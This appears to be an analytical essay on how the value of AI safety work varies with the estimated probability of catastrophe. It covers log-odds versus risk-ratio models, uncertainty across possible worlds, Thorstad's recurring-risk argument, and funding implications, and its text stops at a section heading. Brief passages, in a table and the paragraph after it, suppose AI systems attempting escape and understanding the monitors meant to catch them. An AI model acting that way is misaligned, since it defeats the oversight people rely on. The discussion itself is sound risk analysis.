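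*Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (Deeks, 2002) likewise found, in a sample of 551 systematic reviews, that the risk ratio and the odds ratio were on average more consistent across trials than the risk difference. It found no difference in consistency between the two ratios. A second sample of 114 meta-analyses gives some support to the proportional model, because treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome prevented the most cases per hundred patients in the trials with the highest baseline risk. But a constant odds ratio also implies that this benefit grows with baseline risk until the risk is around 50%, so the pattern counts against the log-odds model only if many of the trials had baseline risks above that.

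Shrier, Poole and VanderWeele challenged the usual evidence against the risk difference in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?* Earlier surveys had counted how often a statistical test detected variation on each scale, but the test may be better at detecting it on one scale than on another. In their example, a treatment does nothing in one population and raises the remission rate from 27% to 46% in a second, so its effect varies on every scale. With 75 patients per group, the test would detect the variation 47% of the time using risk differences and 35% of the time using odds ratios. Others had cited exactly these percentages as evidence that the risk difference is less stable. With different numbers, the test can detect variation more often using odds ratios.

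In the largest comparison, *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (2022), Zhao, Slate and colleagues reanalysed 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses. They estimated *I*², the percentage of variation between studies that is due to real differences rather than chance. With the most common method, the estimate was zero for 48% of the meta-analyses using risk differences and about 56% using either ratio. Among estimates above 1%, the most common values were around 70% for risk differences and 50% for the ratios. Zhao and colleagues note that *I*² is uncertain, especially with few studies or rare outcomes, and they offer the result only as supporting evidence.

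The evidence against a constant risk difference is therefore fairly consistent, though weaker than the number of studies suggests. The tie between the risk ratio and the odds ratio is less informative about AI, because the two measures nearly coincide when the outcome is uncommon. Researchers would need to compare the same treatment at low and very high baseline risks to distinguish the proportional model from the log-odds model. An average over all of medicine could still hide treatments that fit each model well. Deeks warns that even a single meta-analysis usually has too few trials to choose a measure by which one fits best, and recommends also asking which pattern of benefit is clinically plausible.

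### From treatments to safety work

That advice also applies to AI, where it matters more because there are no trials. The next table shows which measure each mechanism keeps constant.

| How the work prevents the outcome | Constant measure | Medical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It blocks a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise occur | Risk ratio | An antibiotic that kills one strain of bacteria | A monitor that catches half of all escape attempts |
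| It removes one cause that nothing else would have stopped | Survival ratio | A drug for a strain that always causes illness if untreated | Stopping one reckless developer |
| It moves a score a fixed distance relative to a threshold | Odds ratio, if the distribution is logistic | A drug that lowers depression scores | Research that may or may not be good enough to solve alignment |

The ratios measured in trials do not carry over to AI. A risk ratio of 0.6 for stroke describes the effect of certain drugs on certain patients, and gives no reason to expect safety work to remove 40% of any risk. Even Sheps's general preference for the risk ratio when a treatment helps may not apply to AI. Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest that the switches behind that preference are common in biology because human ancestors never took modern drugs, so evolution did not remove genes that matter only when someone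 takes one. No similar process has shaped the ways AI could go wrong. A reckless developer could realistically be certain to cause catastrophe unless somebody deals with that developer specifically, though a similar model seems implausible for most infections.

Huitfeldt and colleagues also exclude all-cause mortality from their argument for the risk ratio, because no treatment prevents every kind of death. Estimates of p(doom) usually cover catastrophe by any route, so they have the same problem. As in Howes's example of threats with separate layers of defence, a monitor could halve the risk from one route but lower the total only slightly if the other routes are very dangerous. The proportional model may therefore be accurate for the route the monitor covers but very inaccurate for the total.

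The assumption that responsiveness doesn't depend on baseline risk is also doubtful for AI. Doctors can sometimes check whether high-risk and low-risk patients carry the same strains. In AI, whatever makes the baseline risk high is often also a reason to expect safety work to fail. For example, AI systems may understand the monitor that is supposed to catch them.

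## What changes when the estimate is an average over different possible worlds?

Two people can both say that catastrophe is 50% likely, one because they think the outcome is finely balanced and a little more work could change it, and the other because they think alignment is either easy or hopeless and don't know which. If the log-odds model holds within each possible world, a small project reduces the risk about 25 times as much on the first view as on the second.

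Safety work can look more valuable to a pessimist who doubts their own model. If the model puts the risk of catastrophe at 99.9%, even a small chance that it is wrong can account for nearly all of a project's expected benefit.

### Two ways to be at 50%

Suppose there are several kinds of world we might be in, each with its own risk of catastrophe, *q*. The overall estimate, *p*, is the average of *q* weighted by each world's probability. A small project that lowers the log-odds by *s* natural units in every world lowers the risk in each by *q*(1 − *q*) × *s*.

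1. The average of *q*(1 − *q*) is the average of *q* minus the average of *q*².
2. The **variance** of *q*, its average squared distance from *p*, equals the average of *q*² minus *p*². The average of *q*² is therefore *p*² plus the variance.
3. Since the average of *q* is *p*, this gives

average fall in probability ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*) − variance of *q*] × *s*

The variance can't be negative, so *p*(1 − *p*) is the most that a small project can achieve at a given overall estimate.

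If a world with 1% risk and a world with 99% risk are equally likely, each risk is 0.49 from the average, so the variance is 0.2401. Subtracting that from 0.25 leaves only 0.0099, because both worlds lie on the flat ends of the logistic curve.

All four rows of the next table have an overall risk of 50%.

| Equally likely worlds | Variance | Average effect of a small shift, per unit of *s* | Overall risk after one bit in each world |
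|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 0 | 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 30% or 70% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 35.7% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 43.5% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.2401 | 0.0099 | 49.3% |

In the last row, halving the odds lowers the risk from 1% to 0.5% in one world and from 99% to 98% in the other. The overall odds fall by only 3%, or 0.04 bits, even though the project is worth a full bit in both worlds. Someone who says a project is worth one bit should therefore specify whether they mean within each world or on their overall estimate. If they mean the overall estimate, they have already allowed for the variance and shouldn't subtract it again.

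A large programme that halves the odds seven times in each world lowers the overall risk from 50% to 21.8%. The seventh halving removes about 8.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the first. If the risk were 50% in every world, the same seven halvings would lower it to 0.8%.

### What counts as a possible world?

The formula is awkward because its result depends on how we divide the overall risk into possible worlds, and we can divide the same risk in many ways. A participant in a 2022 forum discussion made this point with urns. Suppose there is a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball. We could describe this as a 50% chance of a 9.9% risk and a 50% chance of a 10.1% risk, or as a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. The average effect of a small shift is 0.09 on the first description and 0.0018 on the second, a fiftyfold difference, although the overall risk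 is 10% on both.

The participant's answer was to divide the possibilities only by things that the work can't change. The difficulty of alignment seems to be one of them, since safety researchers can't choose how hard the problem is. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, discusses a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial, through inventing the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to solving the P versus NP problem in computer science. Hubinger doubts that alignment is as hard as P versus NP but thinks it could easily be as hard as Apollo, and does not expect people to fail if it is only as hard as the steam engine.

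Other differences between worlds depend partly on what people do. In another of the participant's examples, three quarters of experts think that aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI, and a quarter think it won't. The difficulty may already be fixed by nature, or it may depend on who builds advanced AI, since well-funded developers could afford an alignment team while many poorly funded ones could not. If it depends on who builds it, policy could affect which world we end up in.

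In the 1%/99% example, one bit of progress inside each world lowers the overall risk by 0.7 points. One bit of progress on *which* world we get, from even odds to 2 to 1 in favour of the safe one, lowers it by 16.3 points, from 50% to 33.7%. So when the worlds differ widely in risk, a small project looks weak only if it can't influence which world we get.

### Estimates of the spread

The formula requires the variance, which people rarely state when they give their p(doom). The spread of expert opinion is a rough substitute. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in the 2023 survey gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

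If each answer described one equally likely world, the average effect would be 0.083. This is *p*(1 − *p*) at the mean, 0.136, minus the variance, 0.053, and is about 40% lower than the value at the mean. Using the median alone would give 0.048, which is too low because it ignores the minority of high-risk worlds where safety work has a larger effect.

Disagreement between researchers differs from one researcher's uncertainty, though. Each researcher's answer may already be an average over several worlds, in which case the true spread is wider than the spread of answers. Some of the disagreement may also reflect what people have read. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many had little exposure to core ideas in AI safety. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Field also identified two polarised camps, so the average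 may be a figure that hardly anyone in either camp believes.

Asking AI systems doesn't solve the problem. Kauk asked 241 language models the same survey question, and their answers had a mean of 10.2% and a standard deviation of only 4.6 points, a variance that would reduce the effect by about 2%. But Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, and averaging removes the spread we need for the formula.

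### *Dissolving AI Risk*

*Dissolving AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) is the best-known attempt to work out a whole distribution of AI risk. It starts from a model by Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires a series of steps, such as alignment being hard and power-seeking AI systems disempowering humanity. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

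To simulate a possible world, Bates picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. In 5,000 simulations, about 33% of the worlds had a risk below 1%, just over half had a risk below 3%, and about 8% had a risk above 35%. The results lean towards low risk because one low answer is enough to make the product small. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% on the next step can't raise it.

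The simple average of the simulated risks was 9.65%. The next table gives a rough calculation of where safety work would have its effect, using illustrative risks for each band that together match that average.

| Risk in the world | Share of worlds | Illustrative risk | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 51% | 1% | 7% |
| 3% to 35% | 41% | 12% | 63% |
| Above 35% | 8% | 53% | 29% |

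On these figures, the average effect is about 0.068, compared with 0.087 if the risk were known to be 9.65%. The most dangerous 8% of worlds account for over a quarter of the average effect, and the safest half account for very little.

Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, rather than 9.65%, and critics objected to how Bates got it. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which means averaging the log-odds of all the worlds and converting the result back to a probability. One critic pointed out that the 7.6% of worlds with a risk above 35% alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%.

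Another critic used a bet to illustrate the problem. Suppose an event is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of happening. A bet that pays $80 if it happens and costs $20 if it doesn't is worth taking, because the overall chance is 25% and the average gain is $5. Averaging the log-odds instead gives about 9%, and someone who used that figure would turn the bet down, expecting to lose $11 on average.

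The geometric mean is better used to combine the opinions of several people who know about equally much. The second critic suggested using it to combine their answers on each step, then taking the arithmetic mean of the resulting risks. Bates replied that the whole distribution matters more than any single number. That is right for the effect of safety work, but it is also a reason not to use the 1.6%. If the risk were known to be exactly 1.6%, *p*(1 − *p*) would be only 0.016, less than a quarter of the effect in the table.

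The distribution also has weaknesses. Bates drew the answers to each step independently, and acknowledged that the method is very fragile if the answers are correlated. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may well also think a misaligned AI would be hard to contain. Another critic noted that Carlsmith's model requires every step to happen, while a model with many separate routes to catastrophe would produce far more high-risk worlds.

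Kauk reports survey data newer than Bates's, but they measure the spread of opinions about the total risk and don't simulate how that risk arises. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) simulates full distributions from expert estimates, but for the annual harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. In almost all of its nine scenarios, the distribution widened as the assumed AI capabilities increased. If the same is true of catastrophe, the variance will matter more as AI improves, but the cyberattack results can't be used to estimate its size.

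### When a confident model may be wrong

Suppose someone's model of AI development implies a 99.9% risk, but they think there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is really 50%. Their overall estimate is

0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 50% = 94.9%

For a small project, the model alone gives an effect of 0.001 per unit of *s*. Averaging over both possibilities gives

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.026

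This is about 26 times as much, and over 96% of it comes from the world where the model is wrong. Applying *p*(1 − *p*) directly to the overall estimate of 94.9% would give 0.048, nearly twice the correct value, because it leaves out the variance.

How much the doubt matters depends on what the person thinks is true if the model is wrong.

| Chance the model is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Overall estimate | Average effect | Compared with the model alone |
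|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 99.9% | 0.0010 | 1 |
| 1% | 50% | 99.4% | 0.0035 | 3.5 times |
| 10% | 90% | 98.9% | 0.0099 | 10 times |
| 10% | 50% | 94.9% | 0.0259 | 26 times |
| 10% | 1% | 90.0% | 0.0019 | 1.9 times |

The last row has the lowest overall risk but a much smaller effect than the row above it. If the pessimist's main doubt is that AI might be perfectly safe, that doubt lowers their risk estimate but gives them little extra reason to do safety work. They have a stronger reason if they think the problem might be hard but solvable.

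Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that surprises are more likely to make a problem like this harder than easier. That is a reason to give the hopeful worlds a low probability, but harder worlds barely change the calculation. At a 99.9% risk of catastrophe, the effect of additional safety work is already close to zero, so it can't fall much further, while a favourable surprise could multiply it by 250.

It matters whether a p(doom) of 99.9% is the output of one model or a person's overall estimate, after allowing for every way they might be wrong. An overall estimate already includes that doubt, so adjusting for it again would count it twice. If the overall estimate is 99.9%, the chance that they are in a world where the risk is 50% is at most 0.2%. The average effect then can't exceed 0.001, however they divide the remaining possibilities.

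### Acting on the hopeful worlds

If nearly all the expected benefit comes from worlds where the pessimistic model is wrong, it seems natural to choose work that would succeed in those worlds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 proposal to measure "dignity" in log-odds argued that, for someone who wants to raise the chance of survival, it makes sense to favour actions that would help if we are nearer the middle of the curve. This reason doesn't apply to someone who cares only about log-odds, because a one-bit gain counts the same at every point on the curve.

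Maximising the average probability of survival can lead to different choices from maximising the average log-odds. Another commenter compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble equally likely to lead to a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble is better because it gives a 0.55% chance of survival overall. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so a person maximising average log-odds would refuse it. Refusing it is the same mistake as using the geometric mean to set a betting price.

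Yudkowsky accepted the distinction and answered, "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities." In his view, log-odds are a guide for the short term, when survival is unlikely and people expect many more chances to improve the odds. He compared this to a gambler who bets only part of a bankroll so they can keep playing.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) proposed a more hopeful way to think about the same strategy. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should work out which draws could still save the game and prepare for one of them, even if that draw is unlikely. Ladish also thought it reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts will probably fail.

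Yudkowsky and Christiano both warned against turning this into a plan that depends on one convenient assumption. A reader had suggested that, if Yudkowsky was right, the only hope was that the field was mistaken and alignment was easy. Christiano replied that this suggestion was an extreme example of the error, and very different from preparing for realistic lucky breaks.

Yudkowsky objected partly that people don't stop at one assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, and assume it away too. This quickly becomes a bad bet. In the example above, work that helps only in the 10% of worlds where the risk is 50% still has an effect of 0.025. If it also needs a second, independent assumption with a 10% chance of being true, the effect drops to 0.0025. A third such assumption reduces it to 0.00025, a quarter of what ordinary work achieves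 even if the pessimistic model is certainly right.

Desperate plans can also do harm, mostly in the worlds that could have been saved. Suppose a reckless scheme backfires and doubles the odds of catastrophe. If the risk was 99.9%, it rises by only 0.05 percentage points, so the scheme seems harmless. If the risk was 50%, it rises by almost 17 points. "We're doomed anyway" is therefore a poor reason to be reckless for anyone who thinks there is even a modest chance that we aren't doomed.

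Ladish agreed that people should not bet on a particular clever scheme, and said that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. Some readers still thought the card game was a misleading comparison, because a player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI might turn out well. A person who plays for the one they can see may ruin others they haven't noticed. One reader added that an out may just be the next few turns going less badly than expected, in which case a player usually does better by keeping a generally strong position than by staking everything on one card.

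## Is a percentage point of risk worth the same at every level?

If the stakes are fixed, a percentage point of risk is worth the same at 99% as at 50% or 2%. Under the log-odds model, a small project is then worth most at a risk of 50%, where it changes the probability most. But the philosopher David Thorstad argues that surviving this century is worth less if every later century will be just as dangerous. On that assumption, the same project is worth most when the risk is close to zero. If the danger soon passes, the project is again worth most at 50%.

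Yudkowsky's 2022 proposal changes the goal to maximising the log-odds of survival. Equal shifts in log-odds then count equally at every level of risk. This goal may help some people stay motivated, but log-odds are a poor measure of what survival is worth.

### Fixed stakes

Suppose the future is worth *S* if people avoid catastrophe and *C* if they don't. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the future's expected value is (1 − *p*)*S* + *pC*. Lowering *p* by an amount *d* raises this by *d*(*S* − *C*), whatever *p* was. A small project that lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by *s* lowers *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*s*, so it is worth about *p*(1 − *p*)*s* × (*S* − *C*), which is largest when *p* is 50%.

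Fixed stakes are a natural assumption for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, whatever the starting risk. The assumption also works for someone who cares about the distant future, as long as the future they expect after survival doesn't depend on how likely survival was.

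### When the same danger returns every century

People often believe both that existential risk this century is high, say 20%, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more so than reducing poverty, for example. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines this pair of views, starting with a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. In the model, each century humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction *p*, and nothing after extinction has value.

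1. If people survive this century, they gain *v*, plus a 1 − *p* chance of another *v*, a (1 − *p*)² chance of a third, and so on. The total is *v*/*p*.
2. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk lowers the risk by *fp*.
3. The gain is *fp* × *v*/*p*, which equals *fv*.

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. Removing it completely is worth only one century. Thorstad points out that cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

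Reducing risk by one percentage point is therefore worth less to a pessimist. If the risk is 20% per century, survivors can expect five more centuries, so the reduction is worth a twentieth of a century. If the risk is 2%, they can expect fifty, and it is worth half a century.

Thorstad's result holds the fraction *f* constant, as the proportional model does. In the log-odds model, a small project lowers the risk by *p*(1 − *p*)*s*, so the fraction it removes is (1 − *p*)*s*. Putting this in place of *f* gives

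value of a small project ≈ (1 − *p*) × *s* × *v*

The table shows the result for a hypothetical project that shifts this century's log-odds by a hundredth of a bit and does not affect later centuries.

| Risk in every century | Fall in this century's risk, in points | Centuries expected after surviving this one's danger | Value of the project, in years of human existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | 100 | 0.69 |
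| 20% | 0.11 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 0.007 | 1.01 | 0.007 |

The project is worth 99 times as much at a risk of 1% as at 99%, whereas with fixed stakes it would be worth the same at both. Large projects are also worth more when the risk is lower. Halving the odds is worth nearly 50 years when the risk is very low, 33 years at a risk of 50%, and about one year at 99%.

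Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the value of reducing risk more when the risk is low than when it is high. Suppose the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first. Thorstad calculates that removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth half of the present century's value if the risk is 20%, but fifty times its value if the risk is 0.2%. Under the log-odds model, the value of a small project is proportional to (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the risk, so it falls even faster as the risk rises.

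Thorstad also considers work that reduces the risk in every future century at once. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, is worth five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries. In Ord's model, the expected value of the whole future is the value of one century, *v*, multiplied by the odds of surviving a century, or *v*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Halving the odds of catastrophe in every century, which is a fixed step in log-odds, therefore doubles the value of the future. At 20% risk, that value rises from four expected centuries to eight, and at 99%, from about one year to two.

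### If the danger passes

The value of surviving this century depends on the risk in later centuries. It equals *v*/*p* in Ord's model only because the model has the same risk, *p*, in every century. If every later century has some other risk *q*, surviving this one is worth *v*/*q*, whatever *p* is, and safety work is again most valuable when this century's risk is 50%. So the peak moves to the low-risk end only if people who are more pessimistic about this century should also be more pessimistic about all later ones.

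Many pessimists think the danger is temporary. In a view that Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is passing through a **time of perils**, in which it has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If people survive this period, the risk falls to a low level and stays there. Thorstad models this as *N* dangerous centuries followed by safer ones. Removing a fraction *f* of the first century's risk is then worth

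*fv*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*] + *fp*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*

where *V* is the expected value of the future once the dangerous period is over. The first part can't exceed one century's value. The second can be enormous if the later risk is low enough.

When *N* is 1, the formula simplifies to *fp* × (*v* + *V*), so each percentage point is again worth a fixed amount. Replacing *f* with (1 − *p*)*s* gives *p*(1 − *p*)*s* × (*v* + *V*), which peaks when *p* is 50%. The peak stays there even if later centuries are only moderately safe, because a low later risk makes the stakes larger without moving the peak.

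If the dangerous period lasts longer, surviving this century is less valuable because people still have to survive the rest of the period. The main part of a small project's value is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*, which is largest when *p* is 1/(*N* + 1). The last column below gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards. The figures are Thorstad's, except for the first row, which follows from the same formula.

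| Dangerous centuries | Risk per century at the peak | Risk over the whole period at the peak | Value of removing a tenth of a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 20 centuries |
| 2 | 33% | 56% | 16 centuries |
| 5 | 17% | 60% | 8.3 centuries |
| 10 | 9% | 61% | 2.8 centuries |
| 50 | 2% | 63% | 0.1 centuries |

The risk level at which safety work is worth most falls quickly if we measure risk per century, but it stays between 50% and about 63% if we measure risk over the whole dangerous period. Someone whose p(doom) covers the whole period can therefore keep the rough rule that work is worth most when risk is near the middle of the scale.

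Thorstad compares a short and a long time of perils to two cases in which a person has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to make the remaining days happy. People who worry about AI usually have a short period in mind, closer to the weekend case. In Gan's main scenario, for example, the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed.

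### Thorstad's answer

Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils would make reducing existential risk extremely valuable, but doubts that we live in one. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so without further argument we might expect the risk to rise.

One such argument is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and doubts that familiar kinds of progress would be enough. International unity, for instance, would give governments more reason to protect everyone. But if a country with 5% of the world's population began acting for all of humanity, existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. The increase would be smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15%. Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs a change orders of magnitude larger.

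Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's economic model offers one of the best arguments. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. But in the model, the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, and pessimists say societies have failed to do so thus far.

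Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, and the total existential risk at one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine in control of Earth.

Thorstad leaves out the argument most relevant here, that AI itself could end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. He explains in a footnote that this raises too many difficult questions for one paper. When Harris published a summary of the paper on a forum, a commenter objected that this argument is the main reason people believe in the time of perils. Another commenter thought Thorstad was right to keep the paper to one subject, but came to agree that the argument deserved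 more than a footnote.

That omission matters a lot for AI risk. If people build superhuman AI that reliably does what they want, it could help them with every later danger, including the danger from more advanced AI. It could also give them more dangerous weapons, or its successors could be misaligned. Thorstad's paper gives little help in deciding between these possibilities.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that humanity will never reduce existential risk to almost nothing. For example, suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% afterwards and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 20 centuries in the first case and a tenth of a century in the second. The average is about 2.1 centuries, over 95% of which comes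 from the 10% chance that the risk falls.

The peak also moves back towards 50%. If there is the same 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1%, and it otherwise stays at its present level, a small project is worth most when the present risk is 49.6%. With a 1% chance, the peak is still at 45%, and it reaches the low-risk end only when the chance is about one in a thousand. Thorstad finds the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, but that is not enough to justify a probability that low. Recurring risk is therefore a weak reason for someone who maximises expected value to abandon the 50% peak, unless they are almost sure that the danger will last for many centuries.

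### Log-odds as a goal

Yudkowsky published his proposal on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and suggested that people should try to help it "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit. The title presented this as MIRI's new strategy, but according to a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, the title was part of an April Fools' joke. (MIRI did later change direction, moving from technical research to policy and public communication, as MIRI (2024) reported.)

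The log-odds model describes how safety work changes the risk, so a person can accept it without adopting the goal Yudkowsky proposes. The model and the goal can lead to different choices.

Suppose a researcher will soon learn whether the risk is 50% or 99%, and must plan how hard to work in each case. Under the log-odds model, a given amount of work would halve the odds of catastrophe in either case. If the researcher cares about the probability of survival, that work is worth 16.7 percentage points at 50% risk but only 1 point at 99%, so it makes sense to save most of the effort for the 50% case. If the researcher values log-odds for their own sake, the work is worth one bit in both cases, and there is no reason to work harder in one than in the other.

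Yudkowsky has acted more like the first researcher, so he can't have cared only about log-odds. He wrote that he had worked hardest when the curve was steeper, because those times are more important, and that he was now taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard.

He proposed them largely for emotional reasons. When survival looks very unlikely, it is hard to keep working towards it if even a large success would barely improve the chances. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes three ways to avoid giving up. People could change their psychology, which is difficult. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, but a false belief tends to distort their other beliefs and lead to bad decisions. Or they could replace the goal of survival, which they will probably not achieve, with the achievable goal of improving its log-odds. This could also lead to worse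 choices, but according to the piece, Yudkowsky considers it less damaging.

Dignity seems to motivate some people more than others. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish found the phrase demotivating and depressing, but accepted that others might not. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said they would not fight nearly as hard for dignity as for survival. Another thought that most people would find it easier to work for something within their control. These are personal reactions, and nobody seems to have measured how the goal affects people's work.

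### When work is hopeless

A more serious objection is that counting bits can make almost any hopeless project look worthwhile. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million gains one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 66.7%, which adds about 170,000 times as much probability. One commenter, who was not persuaded, described the proposal as a way to justify alignment work even when the chance of success is close to zero.

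Another commenter imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine, because the benefits would be immense, and can't bear to give up as the prospects get worse. The commenter thought this person should switch to something achievable, like a flying car. Measuring progress in bits is misleading here, because doubling a one-in-a-trillion chance of building the machine would still count as a full bit of progress.

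Defenders of continued work on AI can answer that survival is so valuable that even a small increase in its probability justifies a great deal of effort. This is a good answer if the stakes are large enough, but it relies on expected value, not log-odds. One defender who argued this way conceded that hard work would not be worth doing if it could only multiply an unimaginably small chance of survival by five. On the log-odds scale, that would be a gain of 2.3 bits, more than twice the gain from halving the odds of catastrophe when the risk is 50%.

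As a commenter pointed out, maximising the log-odds of survival could also give someone a reason to avoid learning how much danger they are in. Suppose, as in the earlier gamble, that the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. Finding out which is true lowers the expected log-odds of survival by 0.8 bits, even if the discovery changes nothing else. Avoiding that knowledge would defeat much of the purpose of Yudkowsky's proposal, since he wanted people to face the situation as it is.

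Ord's model offers one way to defend the goal of maximising log-odds. If a project halves the odds of catastrophe in every future century, it doubles the expected length of the future at any level of risk. Someone who valued each doubling equally would therefore want to maximise the log-odds, but they would have to accept that going from one expected year to two matters as much as going from a thousand centuries to two thousand. Thorstad and most of Thorstad's opponents measure value by the number of centuries added, which makes the second doubling worth far more.

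Aiming to add the most bits does little harm when people choose between small alignment projects at the same baseline risk, because the project that adds the most bits also raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe the most. But it can mislead people who are deciding how much of their lives to spend on alignment, or whether to give to another cause instead.

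## What should funders do if they think catastrophe is very likely?

Under the log-odds model, a small grant reduces the risk of catastrophe by about a twenty-fifth as much when that risk is 99% as when it is 50%. The grant may still do more good than anything else the money could buy, because so many lives are at stake. Most decisions depend more on how far, and in which direction, a project shifts the log-odds than on whether the risk is 50% or 90%.

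### A small grant at 50% and at 99%

A hypothetical grant lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.001 in natural units, or about 0.0014 bits. If catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, the grant saves about *p*(1 − *p*) × 0.001 × 8 billion lives in expectation, where *p* is the risk before the grant. That is 2 million lives at a 50% risk and about 79,000 at 99%, not counting future generations.

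The last column of the table shows the most a donor should pay for this grant if the best alternative saves a life for $5,000, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Baseline risk | Chance that the grant prevents catastrophe | Lives saved in expectation | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4,000 | 2,000,000 | $10 billion |
| 90% | 1 in 11,000 | 720,000 | $3.6 billion |
| 99% | 1 in 101,000 | 79,000 | $400 million |
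| 99.9% | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $40 million |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10 million | 800 | $4 million |

At $10 million, the grant is well worth making if the probability of catastrophe is 99%, and still worth making at 99.9%. But nobody has measured how far any grant shifts the log-odds. If the true shift is a hundred times smaller than assumed, the most worth paying is $100 million at 50% and only $4 million at 99%, so the grant is worth making at 50% but not at 99%. Pessimism therefore matters most for grants whose effect was already doubtful.

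The 25-fold fall also depends on the log-odds model. Under the log-hazard rule that Gan uses, the fall is about 7.5-fold as the risk rises from 50% to 99%. A funder whose estimate of 99.9% comes from a single model of AI development should first allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

Likely catastrophe also makes many alternatives to safety work less valuable. *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this problem. Suppose a health charity saves a child who would otherwise live another 60 years, but AI may kill everyone in ten years. The child can expect 35 more years if the risk is 50%, but only about 10.5 if it is 99%. That rise in risk cuts the charity's value by about 70%. It cuts the safety grant's value by a factor of about 25, but by a factor of only 7.6 relative to the charity.

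Work on other threats to human survival loses even more value, because it follows the survival-ratio model. Removing one percentage point of pandemic risk lowers the total risk by half a point if the risk from AI is 50%, but by only a hundredth of a point, or 50 times less, if it is 99%. Funders who care mainly about humanity's survival therefore have less reason to switch from AI to pandemics as they become more pessimistic about AI. Work that helps people in the near term keeps more of its value.

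Funders also change their thresholds for grants for reasons unrelated to AI risk. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, the charity evaluator GiveWell lowered its threshold in 2026 from eight times its benchmark to six. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, lowered its own from 2,000 to 1,000 times a different benchmark. Changes of this size could decide whether a borderline grant is funded, but they are small compared with a 25-fold fall.

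### The chance of making a difference

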